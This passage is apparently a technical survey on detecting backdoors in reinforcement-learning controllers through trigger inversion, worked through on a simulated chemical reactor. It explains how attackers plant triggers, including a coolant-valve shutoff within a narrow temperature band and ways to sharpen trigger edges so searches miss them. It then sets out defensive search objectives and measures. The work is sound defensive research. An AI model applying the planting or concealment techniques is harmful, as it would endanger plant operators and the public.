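# Recovering hidden triggers from reinforcement-learning controllers with continuous observations

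## Backdoored controllers and the original method for recovering triggers

Trigger reverse-engineering, also known as trigger inversion, is a family of methods for checking whether a neural network has a backdoor, a hidden rule inserted by an attacker. A backdoored network works normally until its input meets a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger, and then it produces the output the attacker wanted. The methods search for the trigger by optimization, adjusting a candidate change to the input step by step until the network misbehaves. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers, where the trigger is typically a small patch of pixels. They are harder to apply to a network that controls a machine or a chemical plant, because its inputs are continuous sensor readings and the damage builds up over time.

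In the usual setting, a buyer receives a finished network from a third party and never sees how it was made. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It describes trigger inversion as arguably the strongest approach in the program's competitions, though one that requires a lot of computation. It also reports that a detector that works on one kind of network often fails on another.

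### A reactor and its controller

A continuous stirred-tank reactor is a vessel in which chemicals continuously flow in, react and flow out. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) simulates one in three-minute steps. The reactor's controller reads four numbers, which make up the observation: the concentrations of two chemicals, the temperature of the reactor and the temperature of its cooling jacket. Suppose that at each step the controller sets only the opening of a coolant valve, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open), the same scale that *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for a similar reactor. The valve opening is the action, and the policy is the function that maps observation to action, here a neural network.

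The observation may omit part of the plant's full physical condition, which is called its state. In *Self-Optimizing Control*, for example, the policy observes only two temperatures, although its score depends on a concentration.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. After each action the training program computes a reward, a number that scores the result. For a plant of four connected water tanks, *TalkToAgent* (2025) takes the squared gaps between two water levels and their set points, adds a penalty for control effort, and makes the total negative, so that the best possible reward is zero. One simulated run is a rollout; in that plant it lasts 400 steps of 20 seconds. The return is the total reward over a rollout, usually with later rewards discounted:

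G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead, which is five hours of reactor time, counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Training changes the policy's weights to raise the average return. Many training algorithms also fit a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from a given state. The controller can run without the critic after training.

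A backdoored policy is really two policies in one network. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, divide the possible states into a normal set and a triggered set and define the policy piece by piece:

π(s) = π_win(s) if s is in the normal set  
π(s) = π_fail(s) if s is in the triggered set

Here π_win does the job well and π_fail does what the attacker chose. For the reactor, an attacker might pick a trigger region where the reactor temperature is between 131 and 132 °C and the first concentration is between 0.80 and 0.85 mol/L, and have the policy shut the coolant valve there. The controller would pass acceptance tests that never enter this region. The region's boundary isn't visible in the network either, because the same weights compute both π_win and π_fail.

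### How a trigger reaches the controller

An attacker who controls the link between sensor and policy can falsify the readings without changing the plant. In *BIRD*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) model exactly this case, in which the policy acts on the false observation and the next state follows from the true state and that action. Reese and colleagues planted such a trigger in a small grid world by multiplying every observed value by one constant and adding another. Given the altered values, the policy steered the agent into lava instead of to its goal. A falsified observation can be one that the environment would never produce.

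A trigger can also be a physical state of the plant that the sensors report correctly. In a second grid world, Reese and colleagues scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger, a pattern that rarely arose by chance. They consider such in-distribution triggers more realistic because an outsider can seldom tamper with the signal on its way to the network. In a reactor, an unusual batch of feedstock could set off this sort of backdoor with no attacker present.

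The last way to deliver a trigger is through the actions of another agent. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, study simulated contests in which a humanoid falls over once its opponent performs a certain sequence of movements. Reese and colleagues built a version with continuous observations and actions, in which a wheeled robot senses its surroundings by lidar. When bystanders flank or follow the robot in a set formation, it heads for an obstacle instead of its target. In a plant, the other agent would be an upstream unit that varies the feed in a particular rhythm. The readings are true here as well, but the trigger extends over many steps, and the defender does not know how many.

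How the trigger reaches the policy determines what a tester must change in simulation. To imitate a falsified reading, the tester changes the policy's input but not the simulated reactor. To imitate a physical trigger, the tester must put the simulated reactor into the suspect state. Some of these states are bad enough that a clean policy, one trained for the same task without a backdoor, would also perform poorly from them.

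### What the defender has to work with

Access to the weights lets a defender compute gradients, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Most trigger searches follow these gradients. For BIRD, Chen and colleagues assume the defender has the policy, its critic, a clean simulator and enough computing power to test or fine-tune the policy, but not to train a new one. The critic is the most likely to be missing, since a vendor can deliver a working controller without it. PolicyCleanse does not need a critic. Its defender runs the suspect policy in its environment and records observations and rewards.

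Chen and colleagues designed Plan2Cleanse to work without the policy's weights as well, using only a simulator and queries to the policy. They argue that simulators are increasingly available because industry already builds digital twins, which are detailed software copies of real equipment. In their comparison of defenses, they list PolicyCleanse as needing the weights. It needs them to repair the policy by retraining it, but not to search for triggers.

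A defender who can only query the controller can submit an observation and see the resulting valve opening, but cannot learn how that opening would affect the plant. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) have nearly as little access. They can observe the policy's behavior and practice in a clean environment, but they have neither the weights nor a critic. They only flag suspicious steps during operation and do not reconstruct the trigger.

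### Neural Cleanse

Later trigger searches descend from the method in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). The defender has an image classifier and a set of correctly labeled clean images. Getting the classifier to label images from every other class as A normally takes a large change to the images. If the classifier has a backdoor that leads to A, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works can be no larger than the trigger. Attackers who want to stay hidden keep triggers small. The defender therefore searches for the smallest such change for each class and checks whether any class needs an unusually small one.

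A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which is an image's worth of colors, and a mask m, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image x, it gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. The attacks of the time used only those two values. Wang and colleagues allow everything in between because gradient descent can then adjust the mask smoothly. For a target class yₜ, the search solves

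minimize over m and Δ:  ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ · |m|,  for x in X

where f is the classifier, X is the set of clean images and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives yₜ a low probability. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries, and comes to roughly the number of pixels overwritten. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues tune it during the search so that more than 99 percent of the clean images end up in class yₜ. Without the penalty the exercise would be pointless: the search could paste a complete picture of class yₜ over every image and succeed on any network, clean or not.

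One run per class gives one mask size per class. Wang and colleagues look for abnormally small sizes using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A class counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

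In an invented example with seven classes, the median mask size is 96. The distances from the median, in order, are 0, 5, 6, 11, 12, 19 and 65, so the MAD is 11 and the divisor is 16.3.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 65 | 4.0 |
| B | 84 | 12 | 0.7 |
| C | 90 | 6 | 0.4 |
| D | 96 | 0 | 0.0 |
| E | 101 | 5 | 0.3 |
| F | 107 | 11 | 0.7 |
| G | 115 | 19 | 1.2 |

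Class A stands out clearly. With the mean and ordinary standard deviation, it would score only about 2.1, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation. But if the attacker had used a bigger trigger and A's mask had measured 70, its index would be 1.6 and the network would pass the test.

In experiments on six backdoored classifiers for digits, traffic signs and faces, Wang and colleagues measured an index above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean counterpart. The test also wrongly flagged some individual classes, including 23 in a face recognizer with 1,283 classes. On traffic signs, it stopped working once the planted trigger, a white square, grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. It also struggled when more than eight of the 43 signs had their own backdoors. The search still found those triggers, but too few clean classes remained for the infected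 ones to stand out.

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the method with a trigger covering 3.5 percent of the image, well within its intended range. They tried four large networks on two datasets, and the index separated the backdoored network from the clean one in only one of the eight combinations. They also proved that the test can never flag a classifier with two classes. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both numbers lie equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. A controller that can only switch a valve on or off would therefore get the same score with or without a backdoor.

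### What a continuous controller lacks

Wang and colleagues identified extending Neural Cleanse beyond images as the main open question about their method. It has performed poorly on control policies so far; Guo and Huang report scores near chance in one attack setting. The method is hard to apply to the reactor controller, which lacks four things it relies on: a finite set of target classes, a fixed set of clean inputs, inputs in common units, and harm that shows in a single output.

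A traffic-sign classifier has 43 possible answers, so the search runs 43 times. The valve can open to any value between 0 and 1, so the search cannot try every possible target. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in networks that estimate continuous quantities, such as the direction of a person's gaze. The outlier test also fails, because it needs masks from other classes for comparison. Dividing the valve's range into ten settings would give the search a finite list of targets, but a change that drives the valve to one setting nearly drives it to the next, so neighboring settings would probably all have small masks and none would stand out. Objectives written for continuous actions don't need such a list.

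A controller's observations depend on its earlier actions, whereas the clean images in X stay the same regardless of the classifier's output. If a candidate trigger makes the policy shut the valve, the reactor warms up, and the next observation does not appear in any recording of normal operation. A defender can search over observations collected from clean rollouts, but these cover the moment the trigger appears and very little of what follows.

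Pixels share one scale, so adding up mask entries gives a sensible measure of a trigger's size. The reactor's observation mixes moles per liter with degrees Celsius. A shift of 1 is minor for a reactor temperature near 130 °C but drastic for a concentration when the feed itself contains only 5.1 mol/L. The mask formula still works for a vector of readings, and Guo and Huang write it that way (with the mask reversed, so that 1 keeps the original reading). The penalty works less well because it counts the entries the trigger overwrites and ignores how far each one moves. Replacing a reading of 134 °C with 134.5 °C adds the same penalty as replacing it with 400 °C. And with four sensors instead of a thousand pixels, there are few distinct sizes to compare.

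Finally, a label can be judged as soon as it appears, but whether a valve opening of 0.2 is right may depend on what happens afterward. In the contests of Guo and colleagues, a triggered policy was hard to recognize from its first step, and they found it safer to add up the rewards over at least 40 steps. In the reactor simulation, 40 steps represent two hours. A loss computed only on the next action cannot distinguish a brief valve closure that saves coolant from one that takes the reactor past its temperature limit later in the shift.

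## How the search objective and the measure of size change

Neural Cleanse represents each candidate trigger as a mask and a pattern, which suits a patch of pixels. For a controller, it is more useful to represent a trigger as a set of states, because a set can describe a patch, a range of temperatures, or the condition that periodic changes in the feed produce in the plant.

### Triggers as sets of states

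Let s be the list of d sensor readings s₁, …, s_d. A patch trigger fixes the readings in some subset K at chosen values v, so the backdoor fires on

T_patch = { s : sᵢ = vᵢ for every i in K }

A trigger region gives each of those readings an interval:

T_box = { s : lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i in K }

For the reactor's example trigger, K contains the reactor temperature (131 to 132 °C) and the first concentration (0.80 to 0.85 mol/L). The other two readings can take any value. A patch is a box with sides of zero length, so it has no volume in a continuous space and random readings would never land on it. In practice, a trained network also responds to readings close to the patch, which gives the set some volume.

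*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of backdoor states and, separately, a function that turns a normal state and a trigger into a backdoor state. For a patch, this function can only overwrite the readings in K. For a region, an attacker can falsify the readings to match any point inside it, or the plant can drift in by itself. A defender who has recovered the region therefore still doesn't know which route the attacker intended.

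Some triggers don't fit neatly in a box. If the backdoor fires when the reactor is 10 to 11 °C hotter than its jacket, the states that trigger it form a slanted band, and any box that covers the band also covers many harmless states. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) allows a trigger to be an unusual combination of ordinary elements, such as an unexpected arrangement of traffic lights and road markings, but still represents it as a mask and a set of values. For image models, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches limited only by size in the input space assume a static pattern and fail on triggers such as a change of image style. A search over boxes similarly assumes that the trigger has a particular shape.

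*BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, which occupy one step, from sequential ones, which unfold over several. A sequential trigger is strictly a set of histories, but for Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues turn it back into a set of states by including in the state whether the trigger has fired. They treat a patch as a sequence of length one. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the policy still needs access to that information. A network without memory can respond to a past sequence only through traces the sequence leaves in the current readings, such as an opponent's posture or a leftover temperature difference.

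### What the search adjusts

A search for the same region can solve for different unknowns. The counts below are for the reactor with its four readings. The last row assumes an upstream unit that sets the feed's rate and temperature for 40 steps.

| Search variable | How it acts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten readings | s′ = (1 − m) · s + m · Δ | 8 |
| Added perturbation | s′ = s + δ | 4 |
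| Bounds of a box | readings outside [l, u] move to the nearest bound | 8 |
| Starting state | the simulated plant begins at s₀ | 4 or more |
| Another agent's actions | b₁, b₂, …, b₄₀ | 80 |

Most image searches after Neural Cleanse kept its division into a mask and a pattern, according to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022). Overwriting values in this way also works when the trigger is a region of the observation space. For example, setting the reactor temperature to 131.5 °C and the first concentration to 0.82 mol/L activates the example backdoor from any state. However, the search then returns only one point in the region and doesn't show how far the region extends.

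An added perturbation δ is poorly suited to this trigger because the shift needed depends on the starting temperature. Reaching the middle of the interval takes a shift of −2.5 °C from 134 °C and +2.5 °C from 129 °C, so no single δ works for both. If normal operating temperatures are spread evenly over eight degrees, a fixed shift brings only about an eighth of them into a one-degree interval. δ could be made to depend on the state, but the search would then have to find a whole function instead of four numbers.

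Searching over bounds gives the extent directly, and it needs a rule for placing readings in the box those bounds define. Moving each reading outside the box to the nearest bound has the advantage of leaving the others unchanged, but it tests mostly edges and corners. Drawing random points from the box also tests the interior.

The first three search variables in the table imitate falsified readings, while a starting state imitates a physical trigger. A starting state may have more than four coordinates if the simulator tracks quantities that no sensor measures. Chen and colleagues note that Plan2Cleanse can start a new search from any intermediate state, so the trigger does not have to appear at the beginning of a rollout.

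When the trigger is a sequence of another agent's actions, the number of unknowns grows with its length. PolicyCleanse, by Guo and colleagues, trains a second policy to produce the actions instead of listing them one by one, so each action can depend on what has happened so far.

### Four objectives

A(s) is the observation the policy receives after the search applies a candidate trigger to state s, and π(A(s)) is the policy's resulting action. If the policy adds random noise to its actions, π(A(s)) is the average action.

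The nearest relative of Neural Cleanse's loss is the distance to a guessed target action a†:

minimize  average over s of ‖π(A(s)) − a†‖

Attackers use the same expression. In Ma and colleagues' formulation, the attacker chooses the triggers and target actions, then adjusts the network's weights until the distance is small. The defender keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the trigger. *UNIDOOR* (2025) uses distance for continuous actions and, for discrete ones, requires the target action to be the most probable.

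A defender has to guess the target action a†. For a single valve, eleven guesses spaced 0.1 apart cover the range. For six actuators, the same grid has 11⁶ points, or about 1.8 million. Some backdoors have no target action. Guo and Huang, for example, include attacks whose triggered policy takes random inappropriate actions. The objective also doesn't distinguish a backdoor from correct control. A good reactor controller shuts the coolant valve when the reactor is too cold, so a search for readings that shut the valve will succeed on a clean policy by finding the readings of a cold reactor.

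Measuring deviation from the normal action removes the guess. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, developed this objective to test how well ordinary policies withstand false readings:

maximize  average over s of (π(A(s)) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(A(s)) − π(s))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise in the policy's actions. Dividing by it puts different actuators on one scale. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on a valve and 0.2 on a pump, a shift of 0.1 contributes 4 on the valve and 0.25 on the pump. For a policy without noise, Zhang and colleagues replace Σ with the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary squared distance.

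A search that uses ordinary gradient steps cannot start from an unchanged observation, because the deviation there is zero, its lowest possible value, and so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the steps to avoid this problem.

A large deviation need not do harm, and a small one can. Shutting the valve for three minutes may change little in a large reactor, while holding it 0.05 too far closed all day could slowly push the temperature past its limit. Zhang and colleagues did prove a link between action and return:

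largest loss of value ≤ α · largest change in the action distribution

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

The loss is the difference in the policy's return with and without the worst allowed false readings, the change is a total variation distance between 0 and 1, and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 · R_max. But the return can never fall by more than 200 · R_max, because each reward lies between −R_max and R_max. The bound therefore rules out no possible loss once the action distribution changes by more than about 0.01. It can show that a policy that hardly reacts is safe, but it is nearly useless for estimating how much return is lost when the policy reacts visibly.

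Deviation has a more basic defect when the trigger is physical. If the plant really has moved from s to s′, a good policy should act differently, so the action at s is the wrong baseline. The policy's action at s′ should instead be compared with what a clean policy would do there, which the defender doesn't have.

A critic offers a way to judge consequences without running the plant. The version that suits false readings uses a critic Q(s, a), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward:

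minimize  average over s of Q(s, π(A(s)))

The false observation A(s) enters the objective only through the policy π, because the plant is still in s. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier formulation used the altered state as both the critic's state input and the policy's input, and that correcting this made the attacks stronger. Many training algorithms produce only a critic V(s), which takes no action as input. Minimizing V(A(s)) therefore finds readings that would mean low expected reward if they were true, whether or not the policy reacts badly to them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated humanoid, this search did not reduce the average reward, which was 5,271 without it and 5,495 with it. The objection doesn't apply to a search over starting states, because the plant really is in s₀ and V(s₀) is the relevant prediction.

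*ARB4WM* (2026) minimizes predicted value for agents that learn by imagining future states, and notes that a perturbation can do harm through the critic without causing the largest possible action error. For BIRD, Chen and colleagues maximize predicted value instead, because they reason that an attacker's false rewards also teach the critic to value triggered states highly. Whether to minimize or maximize therefore depends on how the critic was trained.

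Either way, errors in the critic affect the search. *Towards Robust Policy* (2024) warns that the approach fails when Q is poorly learned, which is common for policies trained only on recorded data, and fits a new Q to data from running the policy in its test environment. Zhang and colleagues also fit a new Q, with a penalty on abrupt changes in Q when the action changes slightly. Even a new critic can be unreliable for situations that are rare in its training data. For example, clean rollouts contain few cases of a coolant valve shut at 134 °C, so the critic's prediction for that action is largely extrapolation.

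The remaining objective measures the harm itself, as loss of return:

maximize  average G without the candidate − average G with it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that finding the worst false observations for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for an adversary. The policy and the plant together form the adversary's environment, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any standard training algorithm can therefore search for these observations without the policy's gradients. For Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues maximize the same discounted sum of negated rewards, but over another agent's actions instead of false observations.

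Zhang and colleagues ran several searches against the same four policies for simulated robots, with a limit of between 0.05 and 0.15 on the change to each normalized reading. The table gives the average reward per episode; a lower reward means the search did more damage.

| Robot | No change | Random noise | Original critic | Action deviation | Refitted critic | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
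| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Searching on return harmed performance the most on all four robots. On two of them, searching with the original critic did less harm than random noise. The comparison slightly favors the last two columns, which report the best result over several settings.

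None of these policies had a backdoor. The Ant policy was trained normally, yet small false readings made it walk backward. The weakness isn't limited to neural networks either. Zhang and colleagues built a grid world in which a policy stored as a lookup table, optimal under true readings, repeatedly walks into traps when its observed position is off by one square. A large loss of return is therefore weak evidence of a planted trigger. However, the adversary in these experiments could choose a new false reading at every step, while a planted trigger is usually one fixed condition. Limiting a search to one fixed condition removes much of that freedom, though the experiments don't measure how much.

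Loss of return also doesn't measure harm that the reward leaves out. If the reactor's reward tracks temperature and product but not wear on the coolant pump, a backdoor that ruins the pump causes no loss of return. In Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues suggest adding safety signals to the reward for such cases, but this requires the defender to think of the harm in advance. Slow damage can also appear after the rollout ends, so in PolicyCleanse the searching agent stops acting after its attempt, and Guo and colleagues count the target's rewards for another 50 steps.

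### Why the average runs over visited states

All four objectives contain an average over states, so the result depends on which states are used. A policy's behavior is meaningful only in states the plant reaches. Drawing the four reactor readings independently from their full ranges would produce mostly combinations that never occur, such as a cold reactor with a boiling jacket. The training rewards never shaped the network's output for those combinations, so a candidate that scored well on them might have no effect in operation.

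The bound of Zhang and colleagues uses the worst case over all states instead of an average. They replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over states from sampled rollouts so that a computer could optimize it. Every visited state then contributes to the gradient, and the states where the plant spends most of its time contribute most, whereas a maximum would let a single unusual state determine the result.

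The usual formal version is the discounted occupancy distribution, which Chen and colleagues use in BIRD:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps of each rollout carry 63 percent of the weight, and the reactor might be starting up for much of that time. A defender who cares about steady operation can weight all steps equally or begin the rollouts from steady states.

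Averaging over visited states has two drawbacks. First, if a trigger works from only 5 percent of those states, perhaps because it needs a high feed rate, averaging shrinks its measured effect twentyfold. Second, the visited states come from clean rollouts, which include few of the states that follow a trigger. Loss of return avoids the second problem because its rollouts include the states the plant reaches under the candidate trigger.

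The average covers only the states from which the search introduces a trigger, not a rare region the plant might enter by itself. If normal operation reaches that region once in a million steps, a thousand clean rollouts of 400 steps have about a one-in-three chance of reaching it even once, so the search has to put the plant there deliberately.

### How hard a region is to hit

Suppose a controller has six sensors, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the trigger is an interval of width 0.1 on three of them. The region fills 0.1³, or one thousandth, of the space. A uniformly random point misses it with probability 0.999, and N independent points all miss it with probability 0.999^N. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit,

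0.999^N ≤ 0.05,  so  N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 samples. The defender doesn't need to know which three sensors matter. If the trigger constrains all six, its share falls to 0.1⁶, one millionth, and the same confidence takes about 3 million samples. In general the number is close to 3 divided by the region's share of the space. Halving the width of all three intervals in the original example raises it from 3,000 to about 24,000.

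Whether 3 million points is a lot depends on how long it takes to test each one. A modern processor can quickly compute one action for each. Running a 400-step rollout from each takes 1.2 billion simulator steps, which at one millisecond per step would take two weeks on a single processor. For 3,000 points, the rollouts would take 20 minutes. Computing one action may not be enough, because the harm may show only later.

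Finding the first point inside the box takes nearly all the queries. From there, the defender can vary one sensor at a time and halve the interval containing the edge with each query. Ten queries locate an edge to within a thousandth of the sensor's range, so twelve edges take about 120 queries.

Triggers that span a sequence of steps are much harder to find by blind sampling. If the trigger requires the feed rate to lie in a particular tenth of its range on ten consecutive steps, it occupies 10⁻¹⁰ of the possible sequences, and blind sampling needs about 30 billion attempts. Plan2Cleanse builds a tree of possible action sequences and tries more sequences near those that have already lowered the policy's performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can still miss rare triggers and suggest repeating the search with different random seeds. This guidance works when part of the trigger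 sequence already lowers performance. If performance drops only once the tenth step is in place, the first nine steps give the search no guidance.

Sampling uniformly from the whole six-dimensional cube also gives a misleading estimate of how hard a physical trigger is to find. Real sensor readings are correlated, so the states a plant can reach may fill only 1 percent of the cube. If the whole trigger region is reachable, a defender who samples uniformly from reachable states will find it a hundred times faster than one who samples from the whole cube. Sampling from normal operation could be slower than both methods, because an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden will choose states that rarely occur.

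### When gradients help

Gradient search seems to offer an escape from these numbers, since it found triggers among thousands of pixels. With a sharply bounded region it fails. Write b(s) for the strength of the backdoor at s, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

π(s) = π_win(s) + b(s) · (π_fail(s) − π_win(s))

Outside the trigger region, b is constant, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of π therefore equals that of π_win, and following it leads to states where a normal controller would open or shut the valve. The search gets no more guidance toward the trigger from a candidate one hundredth of a degree outside it than from one 20 degrees away.

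A trained network usually has softer edges. As a simple model, take one sensor with a trigger between 0.45 and 0.55 and let each edge follow the logistic curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

b(x) = σ(k(x − 0.45)) · σ(k(0.55 − x))

A larger k makes the edges steeper.

| Position of the reading | b with k = 20 | b with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Center of the interval | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 outside | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
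| 0.3 outside | 0.0025 | about 10⁻¹³ |

Outside the interval, the slope of b is roughly k times its value. A search that starts 0.3 away has a faint slope to follow when k = 20, but when k = 100 the slope is around 10⁻¹¹ and is lost in any ordinary variation in π_win. The problem gets worse as the trigger constrains more sensors. If it constrains three readings and the candidate is 0.3 outside the interval for each, b ≈ 10⁻⁸ even at k = 20.

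The soft edge that helps the defender is a problem for the attacker. With k = 20, the backdoor moves the valve only half of the way toward the attacker's setting at the center of the interval. It still moves the valve 12 percent of the way at a tenth of the range outside the interval, which acceptance tests might detect. An attacker can sharpen the edge by adding training examples from just outside the region, labeled with the correct action. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for every negative input, can make the backdoor's effect exactly flat outside the region.

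Image patches are easier to find with gradients because many pixels each contribute a little, and the fractional mask of Wang and colleagues lets the search build a trigger gradually. When a trigger consists of three narrow intervals that must all hold at once, satisfying one of them barely improves the search objective.

Random variation around a candidate doesn't solve the problem by itself. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used for loss of return estimates its gradient by comparing the results of slightly different actions. If none of these actions activates the backdoor, the comparison contains no information about it, and the search can only find the trigger by chance. A sensible order is to sample broadly first, then use gradients to refine any candidates found.

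Proving that a controller is smooth can also rule out triggers. Suppose the normal valve opening is 0.6 and the backdoor shuts the valve at the center of an interval of width 0.1. The action must change by 0.6 over at most 0.05 of the sensor's range, so its average slope there is at least 12. A proof that the slope never exceeds 5 would exclude that trigger everywhere. Zhang and colleagues can compute guaranteed limits on how much an action changes when the readings change by a bounded amount, but each guarantee covers only the neighborhood of one state, so guarantees at visited states don't rule out a trigger far from those states.

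### Measuring a change in sensor readings

A controller search needs a size penalty for the same reason as Neural Cleanse, but several measures compete for the job. For a change δ in the readings, the common ones are

L0 = number of readings that change  
L1 = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|  
L2 = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)  
L∞ = largest |δᵢ|

L0 suits an attacker who has taken over a few sensors and can make them report anything. Like the mask penalty, it doesn't depend on how far each reading moves, and it has no useful gradient. L1 is a common substitute in optimization because it tends to drive small entries to exactly zero. L2 favors many modest changes over one large one. L∞ limits the change at each sensor separately, regardless of how many sensors change.

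In raw units, all of these measures except L0 depend on the arbitrary choice of unit for each variable. Suppose a candidate lowers the reactor temperature by 2.5 °C and the first concentration by 0.08 mol/L. The L1 size is 2.58, almost all of it from temperature. If concentration is measured in moles per cubic meter instead, the same concentration change is 80 units and the L1 size is 82.5, almost all of it from concentration. A search that penalizes L1 would therefore avoid changing the temperature in the first case and the concentration in the second.

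Dividing each change by the sensor's standard deviation in normal operation removes the units. If the standard deviations are 1.25 °C and 0.04 mol/L, both readings in the example move by two standard deviations, and L1 is 4. Zhang and colleagues apply their L∞ limit to readings normalized this way. Scaling by the instrument's full range is simpler but can mislead. On a thermometer rated from 0 to 500 °C, a 50-degree jump counts as only 0.1, although the reactor may never leave an eight-degree band. Scaling by the standard deviation can also mislead, because a good controller keeps its most important variable nearly constant. That variable's standard deviation is then so small that a harmless half-degree drift can register as ten standard deviations.

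Scaling sensors one at a time still ignores how they move together. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account through C, the covariance matrix of the readings in normal operation:

D(δ) = √(δᵀ C⁻¹ δ)

For example, suppose two thermometers' readings are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. If both readings rise by one standard deviation, the squared Mahalanobis distance is D² = 2/(1 + 0.95), so D ≈ 1.0. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, D² = 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, so D ≈ 6.3. The other measures give the same size for both changes.

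| Change (standard deviations) | L0 | L1 | L2 | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| +1 and −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| +2 and +1.9 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| +3 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9.6 |

The last two rows reverse the order that L0 gives. L0 ranks a change to one sensor reading as smaller than a change to two, but changing one alone breaks a relation that nearly always holds in the plant, while changing both together looks like ordinary warming.

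Whether to penalize Mahalanobis distance depends on the attack. The penalty steers the search toward states that resemble normal operation, which suits a physical trigger but not an attacker who has taken control of one thermometer. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted triggers in an autonomous car's controller, using combinations of vehicle speeds and positions close to genuine ones so that the trigger data would be hard to tell from real traffic. A defender who expects such triggers should heavily penalize states that break the normal correlations between variables.

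The measure needs good data, because a small error in the estimated correlation can more than double the size. Moving the two thermometers apart has a size of 6.3 if the correlation is 0.95 and 14.1 if it is 0.99. C also describes a single cloud of points. If a plant alternates between two operating modes, its mean lies halfway between them, and a state near that mean will seem normal even if the plant never stays there.

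Image searches often add a smoothness penalty, which doesn't carry over to a list of sensor readings. BIRD's penalty sums the squared differences between neighboring entries of the perturbation, which favors solid patches over scattered dots. Neighboring pixels show neighboring parts of a scene, but the order of sensors in a list is arbitrary, set by wiring or programming. A perturbation of 0.2 on two of four sensors has a penalty of 0.12 if it is listed as (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0). Reordering the columns to give (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) lowers the penalty to 0.04 without changing the trigger. A smoothness penalty does make sense over time. A large vessel can't warm by 30 degrees and cool again within two readings, so penalizing jumps between steps removes implausible sequences.

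### Wide regions and reachable states

For a patch, the size of the trigger and the size of the change needed to apply it are both the number of pixels the patch covers. Neural Cleanse depends on this. For a region, the two sizes differ. The region's width determines how easily a random sample hits it, while the change has to cover the distance from the plant's current state to the region's nearest edge.

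Suppose a sensor with a scale from 0 to 1 normally reads about 0.1. A trigger that fires on every reading above 0.5 covers half the range, but reaching it takes a shift of 0.4. A trigger that fires between 0.12 and 0.13 covers one hundredth of the range and is only 0.02 away. A search that penalizes perturbation size will favor the narrow trigger and may miss the wide one, which random sampling would find almost immediately. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay inactive in ordinary operation has a reason to place the trigger far from the usual readings, where a size penalty makes the search less likely to find it.

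A search over box bounds can reward width instead:

maximize  Σᵢ log(uᵢ − lᵢ),  subject to enough damage throughout the box

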